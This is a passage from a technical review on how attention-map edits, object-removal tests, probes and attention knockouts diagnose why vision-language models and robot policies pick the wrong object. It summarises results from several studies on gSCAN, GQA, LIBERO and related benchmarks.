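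The complaint about detached weights does apply here. A hand-made map with a weight of exactly 1 on one cell may be unlike anything a module received in training, and the agent might fail only because the map is unfamiliar. An experimenter can avoid this by using a map that the same network produced for another command in the same scene. It is worth trying both kinds, because a hand-made map removes any information that the network's own map holds in its faint weights.

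Kuo and colleagues' design suits such experiments because a child module passes only its attention map to its parent. Replacing that map at every time step from the start therefore removes all information about the original phrase from what the parent receives. In the text classifiers, changing the weights leaves every word vector as it was, and each vector may describe the whole text. Even in the module network, the new map may not affect the parent's output, for instance if the parent selects objects using patterns learned in training. The output may also depend on small weights in the map instead of the largest one.

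### Replacing a single map

The failed command "pull the small green square" shows how the test would work. The scene contained green squares of sizes 2 and 4, a red square of size 3 and a green circle of size 1. The "square" module left a weight of 0.10 on the circle, the "small" and "green" modules worked correctly, and the agent pulled the circle.

An experimenter would replace the "square" map with the correct one, which has a weight of one-third on each square and 0 on the circle, and then run the later modules. Given the numbers in that example, the "green" map should then put a weight of 0.94 on the green square of size 2. If the agent pulls that square, the stray weight on the circle was a cause of the error.

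Someone who suspected "small" might instead replace its map with weights of 0.76, 0.05 and 0.19 on the three squares in the order listed and 0 on the circle. That would also lead to 0.94 on the right square, which would seem to confirm the wrong suspicion. Correcting any map after the fault can repair the action, so the experimenter should start at the leaves, correct one map at a time, and note the first correction that works.

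Even this experiment can miss a second defect. In this example, a weight of up to about 0.08 on the circle would have been harmless. If "square" had left only 0.02 there and a faulty "small" module had amplified it, removing the 0.02 would still have repaired the action. The experimenter should therefore also check whether "small" returns the right output for the input it receives.

Correcting a map shows only that the agent can be led to the right object. A harder test is to move the weight to an object that the command doesn't describe, such as the red square. That object is heavy, since its size is 3, so the agent should go to it and also pull twice for each cell. This would show that it uses the features of the highlighted object as well as its location. The possible outcomes are:

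| Change | What the agent does | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the "square" map | Pulls the right square | The weight on the circle helped cause the error |
| Correct the "square" map | Still pulls the circle | A later module restores the circle or ignores this map |
| Correct the "green" map | Goes to the right square but pulls it wrongly | There is a second fault, in handling the object |
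| Correct the "green" map | Still pulls the circle | The "pull" module doesn't follow the map's peak |
| Move the "green" map's weight to the red square | Pulls the red square, twice per cell | The map controls the choice of object |
| Make the same move only after the first step | Still pulls the circle | The agent had already stored its target in memory |
| Shuffle the faint weights and keep the peak | Switches to another object | The faint weights affect the choice |

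A single run could mislead, so the experiment needs many commands, including ones that the agent originally carried out correctly. One simple score for moving the weight to object $j$ is

$$\Delta = P(\text{agent goes to } j \mid \text{weight moved to } j) - P(\text{agent goes to } j \mid \text{original map})$$

If the agent goes to the new object in 170 of 200 edited runs and in 6 of the 200 original runs, the score is 0.85 − 0.03 = 0.82. To check that the editing itself does not disrupt the agent, the original map can be put back by the same method, which should change nothing. None of this requires retraining, and a program could make the maps and score the runs using gSCAN's records of every object's position.

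No published study appears to have run this kind of experiment on a network of word modules. Kuo and colleagues trained separate networks that passed different kinds of message. Their comparison shows which design learns best, but not whether a given agent follows its maps. Subramanian and colleagues scored the modules' outputs against the correct boxes, but did not put the correct boxes into the network to see whether the answer changed. That test would be especially informative for their flexible counting module, which can compensate for wrong probabilities.

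### The closest published experiments

The nearest equivalent comes from a model that describes the difference between two pictures. In *TAB*, Rahmanzadehgervi, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) rebuilt an existing captioning model so that all visual information reaching its language part passes through one attention map. The original's last attention layer had 12 heads and a skip connection, which adds the layer's input to its output, letting information bypass the attention. They kept a single head, removed the first skip connection, and multiplied the weights by the total weight on the image. When that total is 0, no visual information reaches the language part.

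Setting the whole attention map to zero always produced the caption that nothing had changed. This confirms that visual information reaches the language part only through the map, although the design nearly guarantees this result, since the language part has nothing to describe without visual input. Moving the attention weight to the object that had actually changed is a better test, and it improved the captions. In the published example, the same edits to the original model's attention did not change its caption.

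This experiment comes close to testing wrong-object errors. Naming the wrong object was a major fault of the rebuilt model, and Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues compared the named object with the correct one before and after each edit. But the model has one map per picture and none for individual words, so the edit can't show which word caused an error. Its training also included boxes around the changed objects, whereas the word modules in gSCAN learn from actions alone. The result shows that a map can control a model's choice of object if the design keeps information from bypassing the map. This is encouraging for networks that pass only maps between modules.

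In the study by Alipour and colleagues, some participants redrew the system's attention maps. The system multiplied its image features by each new map and answered again. Participants tried to correct the first answer if it was wrong and change it if it was right. The system also passes its representation of the question directly to the stage that chooses the answer, so an answer that stays the same under a new map might come from the question alone. A network restricted to attention maps would largely rule out that explanation.

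### Removing objects from the picture

Another kind of intervention leaves the attention alone and removes objects from the input, which makes it possible to compare models with very different designs. Reich, Putze and Schultz (2023), in *Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA*, used it to test whether models answer questions about photographs from the relevant objects. Each model answered every question three times: with all detected objects, with only the relevant ones, and with only the irrelevant ones. An answer counts as well grounded if

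$$\hat{a}_{all} = \hat{a}_{relevant} \quad \text{and} \quad \hat{a}_{all} \neq \hat{a}_{irrelevant}$$

For "What color is the cup?", the answer should stay the same when everything except the cup is removed from the picture, and change when the cup itself is removed. The second condition is necessary because a model that ignores the picture would pass the first. The measure doesn't require the answer to be correct, so a model can use the right cup and still get its color wrong.

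Reich and colleagues tested the models on GQA, whose questions come with annotations of the relevant objects. Some of the results, in percent of questions, were:

| Model | Correct with all objects | Correct with irrelevant objects only | Well grounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAC, one general unit repeated | 59.2 | 44.3 | 22.6 |
| UpDn, simple attention over objects | 58.0 | 44.3 | 25.4 |
| MCAN, transformer | 65.8 | 44.6 | 26.4 |
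| MMN, transformer with modules | 68.2 | 43.9 | 28.2 |
| DFOL, neural and symbolic | 57.5 | 36.7 | 30.2 |
| VLR, modular and symbolic | 57.4 | 36.0 | 36.2 |

Many of the intermediate steps of MMN, the Meta Module Network, differed from those of a symbolic program. MMN gave the most correct answers in this table, but only about a third of them were well grounded. Without any of the relevant objects, it still answered 43.9 percent of the questions correctly. Its modules gave it a lead in grounding of less than 2 points over MCAN, a transformer without modules. VLR, which Reich and colleagues designed to put grounding ahead of accuracy, did considerably better.

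Small gaps between models are hard to interpret because the object detector also affects the grounding score. When UpDn received features from a different detector, its score rose from 25.4 to 33.2, much more than the difference between MMN and MCAN. The scores may also be too low for all models. If a question is about a soccer player's jersey, the annotation may mark only one player and leave teammates in the same jersey among the "irrelevant" objects. When the marked player is removed, a model that uses the teammates' jerseys gives the same answer and fails the test. On yes-or-no questions, a model may also repeat its answer by chance after the relevant object is removed.

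Reich and colleagues also compared the results with UpDn's attention by scoring how well the highest-weighted objects matched the relevant ones. The average score was 60.9 for well-grounded answers and 26.6 for the others. With Grad-CAM, the scores were 10.4 and 8.5. In this fairly simple model, attention was a useful but imperfect guide to whether an answer depended on the right objects. *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA* (2024) still prefers removal tests, citing evidence that changing the input measures a model's reliance on objects more faithfully than attention or Grad-CAM does.

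Grounding mattered more on a test set that makes it harder to guess from patterns in the training answers. About 55 percent of MMN's well-grounded answers were correct on this set, down from 66 percent on ordinary questions. For its poorly grounded answers, the share fell from 53 to 36 percent. These comparisons are between different questions, so some of the gap may reflect their difficulty.

Replacing an attention map traces an error to a word more precisely than removing an object from the scene. If an experimenter deleted the green circle from the scene with the failed "pull" command, the agent would probably pull the small green square, whether "square" had failed to exclude the circle or a later module had restored it. Deleting the circle also changes the input to every module, including "small", whose output depends on the other objects in the scene. Correcting the "square" map leaves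 the scene unchanged and can distinguish between the two faults.

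## Attention and reference in models without word modules

A current vision-language model processes the picture and the sentence together in one large transformer, with no module for "small" or "cylinder". Researchers can still turn its attention weights into heat maps, but a bright cell there is weaker evidence about what a phrase refers to than one in a module network's map.

### A thousand maps for every word

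An image encoder cuts the picture into patches and converts each patch into a vector, called an image token. The image tokens and the words of the question form one sequence. LLaVA-1.5-7B, a widely studied open model, has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, so it computes 1,024 attention maps over the image for every word it produces.

In the network of Kuo and colleagues, the "yellow" module learns about the "small" module's result only through one map. In a transformer, information has many ways around any single map:

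- Other heads in the same layer attend to the image with different weights, and the layer combines their outputs.
- Skip connections carry each position's earlier contents past the attention step.
- Image tokens exchange information, which mixes context between patches.
- Words collect visual information and pass it on to other words.

The last route can make a map look empty even when the model is using the object. Suppose that in layer 14 the word "cylinder" attends to the blue cylinder and copies its features. In layer 20, the position that produces the answer attends to the word "cylinder" and so receives information about the object, although its own map may show no weight on the object.

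### Reducing the maps to one picture

To make a heat map, a researcher usually takes the attention from one position, such as the one that produces the answer, and averages it over heads and layers. The score for image patch $i$ is

$$e_i = \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{\ell \in L}\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} a_i^{(\ell,h)}$$

where $L$ is the chosen set of layers, $H$ is the number of heads per layer, and $a_i^{(\ell,h)}$ is the weight that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives to the patch.

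Averaging attention across heads can hide the head that matters. In a layer with 32 heads, for example, one head might put 0.90 of its attention on a blue cylinder and none on a green one, while each of the others puts 0.05 on the blue cylinder and 0.10 on the green one. The average is then 0.08 for blue and 0.10 for green, so the heat map peaks on the green cylinder. The model will still choose the blue one if later layers rely on the specialized head.

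The choice of layers also makes a large difference. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared heat maps with regions that people had marked as the evidence for an answer. They measured the match by AUROC, which here is the probability that a patch inside the marked region gets more weight than a patch outside it. A score of 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

| Layers averaged | LLaVA 7B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Qwen2.5-VL 32B | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 27B |
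|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 68.2 | 59.4 | 51.3 | 56.5 | 55.4 |
| All | 75.9 | 68.5 | 57.0 | 59.5 | 61.8 |
| Second half | 78.0 | 79.5 | 67.6 | 65.9 | 68.1 |
| Best tenth | 83.6 | 85.2 | 79.1 | 80.0 | 81.2 |

For the larger Qwen model, the same questions produce a map that is either close to chance or fairly good, depending only on which layers are used. Even a map that scores 85 puts a lot of weight on irrelevant patches. If the evidence covers 10 of 1,000 patches, a typical evidence patch ranks below about 150 irrelevant ones.

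Liu and colleagues found the best tenth of the layers by checking every layer against marked evidence for 100 example questions. This is a sensible way to build a tool that locates evidence, but it is less convincing as a way to explain the model's answer, because it selects the layers whose maps match the evidence people marked. A layer whose map looks wrong may have more influence on the answer.

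These scores also seem to conflict with *AnswerMap*, which found raw attention at or below chance for identifying the object a phrase describes, but the tasks differ. All four datasets that Liu and colleagues used contain questions about written text, in photographs, documents, receipts or infographics. A layer that highlighted printed words regardless of the question could do fairly well on some of them, but it wouldn't help tell a blue cylinder from a green one. A simple check is to ask two different questions about the same picture and see whether the highlighted region moves.

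### Attention on the evidence behind wrong answers

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the first layer spreads its image attention almost evenly, and layers 6 to 11 give the image little attention. Layers 16 to 26 concentrate on a few small regions, often the ones that contain the answer. Liu and colleagues then separated the questions that models answered correctly from those they answered wrongly. In both groups, the deeper layers gave more attention to the marked evidence than to the rest of the image, a pattern Liu and colleagues call "seeing but not believing".

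Next they tested whether drawing attention to the evidence would improve the answers. They turned the heat map from the best layers into a smooth mask with values $m$ between 0 and 1, multiplied each pixel by $0.5 + 0.5m$, and asked the question again. A fully highlighted pixel keeps its brightness, and a pixel with no highlighting loses half of it. The percentage of answers that exactly matched the correct one rose for all eight models:

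| Model | Original image | Highlighted image | Source of the heat map |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 38.5 | 49.6 | Qwen2.5-VL 7B |
| LLaVA-NeXT 13B | 49.4 | 54.1 | Qwen2.5-VL 7B |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 73.4 | 78.4 | Itself |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 69.3 | 75.8 | Itself |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.6 | 61.2 | Itself |
| Gemma 3 27B | 69.3 | 75.3 | Itself |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 79.3 | 83.2 | Qwen2.5-VL 7B |
| InternVL3.5 14B | 79.3 | 82.9 | Qwen2.5-VL 7B |

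Half of the models used an attention map from another model because extracting their own took too much memory. These models gained 5.8 points on average, compared with 5.5 for the models that used their own maps. The largest gain, 11.1 points, came from a borrowed map. A gain from a borrowed map can show that highlighting helps, but not that the model had already found the evidence itself.

When the image was highlighted, the prompt also included an instruction to use only words from the picture, especially from the highlighted region. When only an exact match counts, that instruction could raise the score even without highlighting. Liu and colleagues tested a general instruction to focus on the relevant evidence, which changed accuracy by less than a point, but it did not limit models to the picture's words. Removing parts of the method gave better evidence that the map itself matters. Accuracy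 fell by 2.4 points without layer selection and by 5.1 points without smoothing.

### From attending to perceiving

Attention weights alone don't show that a model sees what is in a patch. A head's weight on a patch determines how much of that patch's vector the head copies, but not what the vector contains. If the encoder has blurred a line of small print, the head copies the blurred version even with a weight of 0.9.

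The highlighting experiment partly addresses this. Darkening the surroundings adds no detail to the evidence, so a model that then answers correctly was able to read it. But the encoder processes the altered picture from scratch and may represent the text differently, so the original image tokens may not have contained the answer even though the original picture did.

A more direct approach is to look for the information inside the model, as Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, did. They altered pictures of familiar things, for instance by giving a puma a fifth leg or an Audi logo a fifth ring, and asked models to count. Five leading models of the time, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly but only 17 percent of those about the altered ones. In 76 percent of cases they gave the answer that would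 be right for the familiar version. On animal legs their accuracy was 2 percent, while people who saw the picture for two seconds reached 94 percent. (These models are now well over a year old, so the scores say little about the best current ones.)

Vo and colleagues displayed the final layer's attention in a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, as it produced its answer. On the altered Audi logo, the map highlighted all five rings, but the model answered "4". They judged such maps by eye and did not report how often this happened. Using the final layer is also debatable because the maps differ so much between layers.

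Their test of what the features contain is stronger. They used LLaVA-OneVision, another small model, and trained simple linear classifiers to tell four-legged from five-legged mammals using its internal features:

| Source of the decision | Four or five legs | Four or five rectangles |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier on the image encoder | 95.3% | 99.4% |
| Classifier after conversion for the language model | 91.2% | 98.4% |
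| Classifier on the last layer of the language model | 89.1% | 100.0% |
| The model's own answer | 49.7% | 65.5% |

The model answered "4" for 99.4 percent of the five-legged animals, although its last layer still contained the information needed to do better. As with the Segment masks in IEP-Ref, the model does not necessarily use information that a trained classifier can find. The classifier may also have relied on other traces of editing, because an image generator made each five-legged animal by editing a picture of a four-legged one. The gap between classifier and model is smaller for the rectangles, a simpler test without familiar subjects.

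A good attention map can narrow down the source of an error without identifying it. In the Audi example, the map is evidence against a wrong-object error, since the model attended to the rings, the correct object. But the encoder may have lost a ring, the language model may have miscounted, or the model may have relied on a memorized fact about Audi instead of the image.

### Errors before and after recognition

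Behavioural tests can narrow this down without any maps. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, sorted failures on questions that require outside knowledge, such as "What area is this insect native to?". Their procedure asks further questions about the same picture:

1. Is this a pale tussock moth? The model must say yes to the right name and no to three wrong ones. Otherwise, the failure counts as an unknown entity.
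2. If the model recognizes the moth but answers the original question wrongly, what does it answer when the question names the moth?
3. If the answer is now right, the model had the fact but couldn't recall it from the picture. If it is still wrong, the fact counts as unknown.

They applied this to four open models and two datasets, one on plants and animals and one on celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings. The ranges across the four models, in percent of all questions, were:

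| Outcome | Plants and animals | Celebrities, landmarks and others |
|---|---|---|
| Entity not recognized | 6.4–26.4 | 9.2–22.7 |
| Recognized, fact not recalled from the picture | 13.0–21.3 | 14.4–21.0 |
| Recognized, fact unknown | 50.7–63.8 | 36.8–37.7 |

Most failures therefore came after recognition. In many of them, a heat map of the moth would look right, and neither a better map nor more attention to it would supply the missing fact. This may not hold for a command like "push the small blue cylinder", which requires choosing among similar objects but no outside knowledge. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* hardly tests that choice, because its questions mostly concern the main subject of a picture.

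The categories describe how a model behaves under these tests, and the paper does not present them as causes. A model could confirm the right name when offered it and still represent the insect too vaguely to answer the original question. Still, small classifiers predicted the type of failure from the model's internal features before it answered, and the system used the prediction to choose a remedy, such as naming the entity or supplying a fact. Accuracy rose by 31 to 39 points, although much of that gain came from facts that GPT-5 provided.

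### Attention scores and knockouts in robot policies

Robot policies now often use the same kind of transformer. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction and produces movements. In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) examined two such models, π0.5 and OpenVLA, mainly on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks. They measured where the models' attention went and also blocked it to see whether the robot still succeeded.

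They averaged the attention from the action positions to the image and compared it with the simulator's record of where everything was. The patch with the most attention fell on the robot or a task object 96 percent of the time in OpenVLA and 63 percent in π0.5. Anyone comparing the heat maps would probably conclude that OpenVLA's actions depend more closely on what it attends to than π0.5's do.

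The knockouts point the other way. Shi and colleagues blocked attention in all layers, either between image and text while the model processed its input, or from the actions to the text or the image while it produced movements. Success rates over 200 runs per group of tasks, in percent, were:

| Blocked attention | Long tasks | Goal | Spatial | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *π0.5* | | | | |
| None | 93.5 | 96.0 | 98.5 | 99.5 |
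| Actions to image | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Actions to text | 39.0 | 96.5 | 99.0 | 98.0 |
| Between image and text | 0.0 | 11.5 | 77.0 | 71.5 |
| Between image and text, and actions to text | 71.5 | 10.5 | 70.5 | 46.0 |
| *OpenVLA* | | | | |
| None | 58.0 | 74.5 | 75.5 | 74.0 |
| Actions to image | 1.0 | 16.0 | 44.0 | 32.5 |
| Actions to text | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Between image and text | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

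OpenVLA still completed 44 percent of the Spatial tasks when its actions could not attend to the image. Its input places the image before the instruction, and each position can attend only to earlier ones, so the text positions can collect visual information and pass it to the actions. A map of attention from actions to image does not show this route. The route also makes the next row of the table harder to interpret, because blocking the text removes both the instruction and the visual information stored there.

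In π0.5, image and text attend to each other, so the image tokens can take in information from the instruction before the robot moves. This would explain why blocking the text afterward made almost no difference on three of the four groups. An attention map over the image may therefore depend on the words even when the actions don't attend to them.

Blocking both routes in π0.5 should prevent the instruction from affecting the actions. The robot still completed 71.5 percent of the long tasks and 70.5 percent of the Spatial ones, presumably because the scene alone often shows what to do. On the ten Goal tasks, which all take place in the same scene, its success rate was 10.5 percent, about what it would get by always performing the same task. A high score on the other task groups is therefore weak evidence that the policy identifies what a phrase refers to.

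Knockouts can also mislead. On the long tasks, blocking only the attention between image and text reduced success to zero, but also blocking the text from the actions brought it back to 71.5 percent. The first result therefore doesn't show that the tasks required combining image and text, since text that had never been combined with the image seems to have disrupted the actions. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that a knockout shows what a model needs under that particular intervention, and that the failures it causes may not resemble natural ones.

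Their attention scores are also weak evidence for diagnosing wrong-object errors, because the 96 and 63 percent count a peak on the robot's own arm as a hit. For task objects alone, they compared the top tenth of patches with the object's area and found an average IoU of 0.15 for OpenVLA and 0.14 for π0.5. The objects are small, which makes these scores look worse than they are. If an object covers 10 patches and the measure always selects 26, even a perfect map scores 10/26, or 0.38.

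Removing things from the camera image shows more clearly what the policies need. When Shi and colleagues replaced the target object with background, π0.5's success fell by 76 points on average. OpenVLA's fell by 48 points, less than the 69 points it lost when they removed the robot instead. When they changed the object named in the instruction, replacing "moka pot" with "frypan" reduced success from 75 to 30 percent, but other replacements had little effect. A drop shows that the word affects the robot's behavior, but not that the robot reached for the frying pan.

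### The same scene with another object named

Changing the named object while keeping the scene fixed tests reference directly, since a policy that ignores the phrase will behave as before. The "Task" version of the LIBERO-PRO benchmark does this by naming a different object in a familiar scene, while the "Position" version swaps the objects' places and keeps the instruction the same. A policy that repeats a motion learned in training fails both. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) also reports that a policy may perform its usual motion even when the instruction is nonsense.

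*APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes such failures to the training data. A demonstration may contain hundreds of images, each paired with its own movement, but only one instruction. If the scene usually reveals the task, the policy can learn to act from the images and neglect the words. The paper's remedy is two-stage training for the part that produces movements. That part first learns from images alone which movements are plausible, and then learns to choose among them according to the instruction.

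Averaged over LIBERO-PRO's four groups of tasks, the success rates were:

| Policy | Objects swapped | Different object named |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0% | 0% |
| π0 | 0% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 21% | 1% |
| LangForce | 7% | 21% |
| APT | 27% | 28% |

π0.5 exceeds 90 percent on each of the ordinary LIBERO groups in the tests by Shi and colleagues, yet it almost never succeeds when the instruction names a different object in the scene. LangForce, which training encourages to make actions depend on the instruction, does better with new names but worse with new positions. APT's average of 28 percent hides a wide range, from 62 percent on the Spatial tasks to 12 percent on the long ones.

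As in gSCAN, a model can fail here without choosing the wrong object. Xu and colleagues report that in one group, APT usually followed the instruction but hit obstacles.

On a real robot, with objects not seen in training, π0.5 completed 36 of 80 ordinary pick-and-place trials and APT completed 61. Some of π0.5's failures came from grasping the wrong object. In cluttered scenes it often confused objects of similar color, such as an eggplant and grapes. APT made few such errors, although it sometimes confused similar-looking places to put things when one instruction combined two tasks.

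### Finding the step where the choice goes wrong

Chavan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters, When?*, separated wrong choices from poor handling by scoring each step of a task. They studied ACT, a policy that learns one task from demonstrations and takes no verbal instructions, so its "referent" is the object and container it was trained to use. They then added competing objects that shared the target's color or shape.

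In clean scenes, the policy completed 99.7 percent of runs of the harder task. With three objects of the target's color in the scene, it picked up the right one only 39.2 percent of the time. When it did, it lifted the object in 93.8 percent of cases and then placed it correctly in 95.5 percent. Multiplying the three rates gives an overall success rate of about 35 percent, with nearly all the loss in the first step. When other containers had the same shape as the right one, the robot picked up the correct object 97.5 percent of the time but then placed it correctly in only 33.9 percent of cases.

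These figures show which step, object and property are involved, which is close to what a module network's maps are meant to provide. But they describe many runs and can't be used to explain a single failure. The pattern of color for objects and shape for containers may also be specific to the items in the test.

Chavan and colleagues used the diagnosis to change the training. They pasted competing objects into the demonstrations, trained one attention head to attend to whichever object or container was relevant at the time, and gave the policy a small picture of its target. With competitors of every kind present, success on the harder task rose from 14.0 to 88.5 percent. Pasting in objects alone raised it to 64.0 percent, but the comparison does not separate the effects of the other two changes. On a real robot arm, the original policy failed all 20 trials of this task, and the modified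 one succeeded in 12.

Chavan and colleagues treat the attention maps as diagnostic, not as causal explanations. They tested the choice of target in a separate task with cups by replacing the picture of the target with a picture of a competing cup. The robot then chose the competitor between 35 and 91 percent of the time, up from at most 1 percent. The target picture therefore controls the choice, although less reliably in some conditions than in others.

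### What disappears with the modules

When the module network was told to "pull the small green square" and chose a green circle instead, its attention maps showed that the error came from the "square" module. If π0.5 made the same mistake, a researcher could average the attention from its actions and perhaps find a bright spot on the circle. This would suggest where the robot was heading, but not whether the model had missed the shape or given too much weight to the size.

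The attention from the word "square" cannot replace the map that a word module would produce. Nothing requires that position to mark squares, and its contents may already include information from the rest of the sentence. Other positions can use those contents without receiving its attention map. An experimenter who wants to correct how the model interprets "square" has no single map to replace and must choose among hundreds of heads, and the information may still take another route. Outside researchers cannot see the attention weights of many of the strongest models.

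Without word modules, a researcher can still partly diagnose an error by changing the scene and the words. If the robot pulls the circle whether the command says "circle" or "square", it is ignoring the shape word. If it fails only when the circle is smaller than the square, size is involved. Recording the attention during the same runs would show whether the heat map moves when the robot's choice changes. A map that did so repeatedly would deserve more trust.

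Another option is to make the model output its selection in a form that the next step must use. Moondream, a model with 2 billion parameters, can return a list of points, one for each thing it finds. In their tests with altered pictures, Vo and colleagues used the length of this list as the answer. Moondream counted the legs of the altered animals correctly 74 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the five much larger models. It got none of the patterned grids right, so pointing does not guarantee accuracy. But because the count comes from the list alone, a person who sees a wrong total can check the points against the picture and find the missing or extra one.
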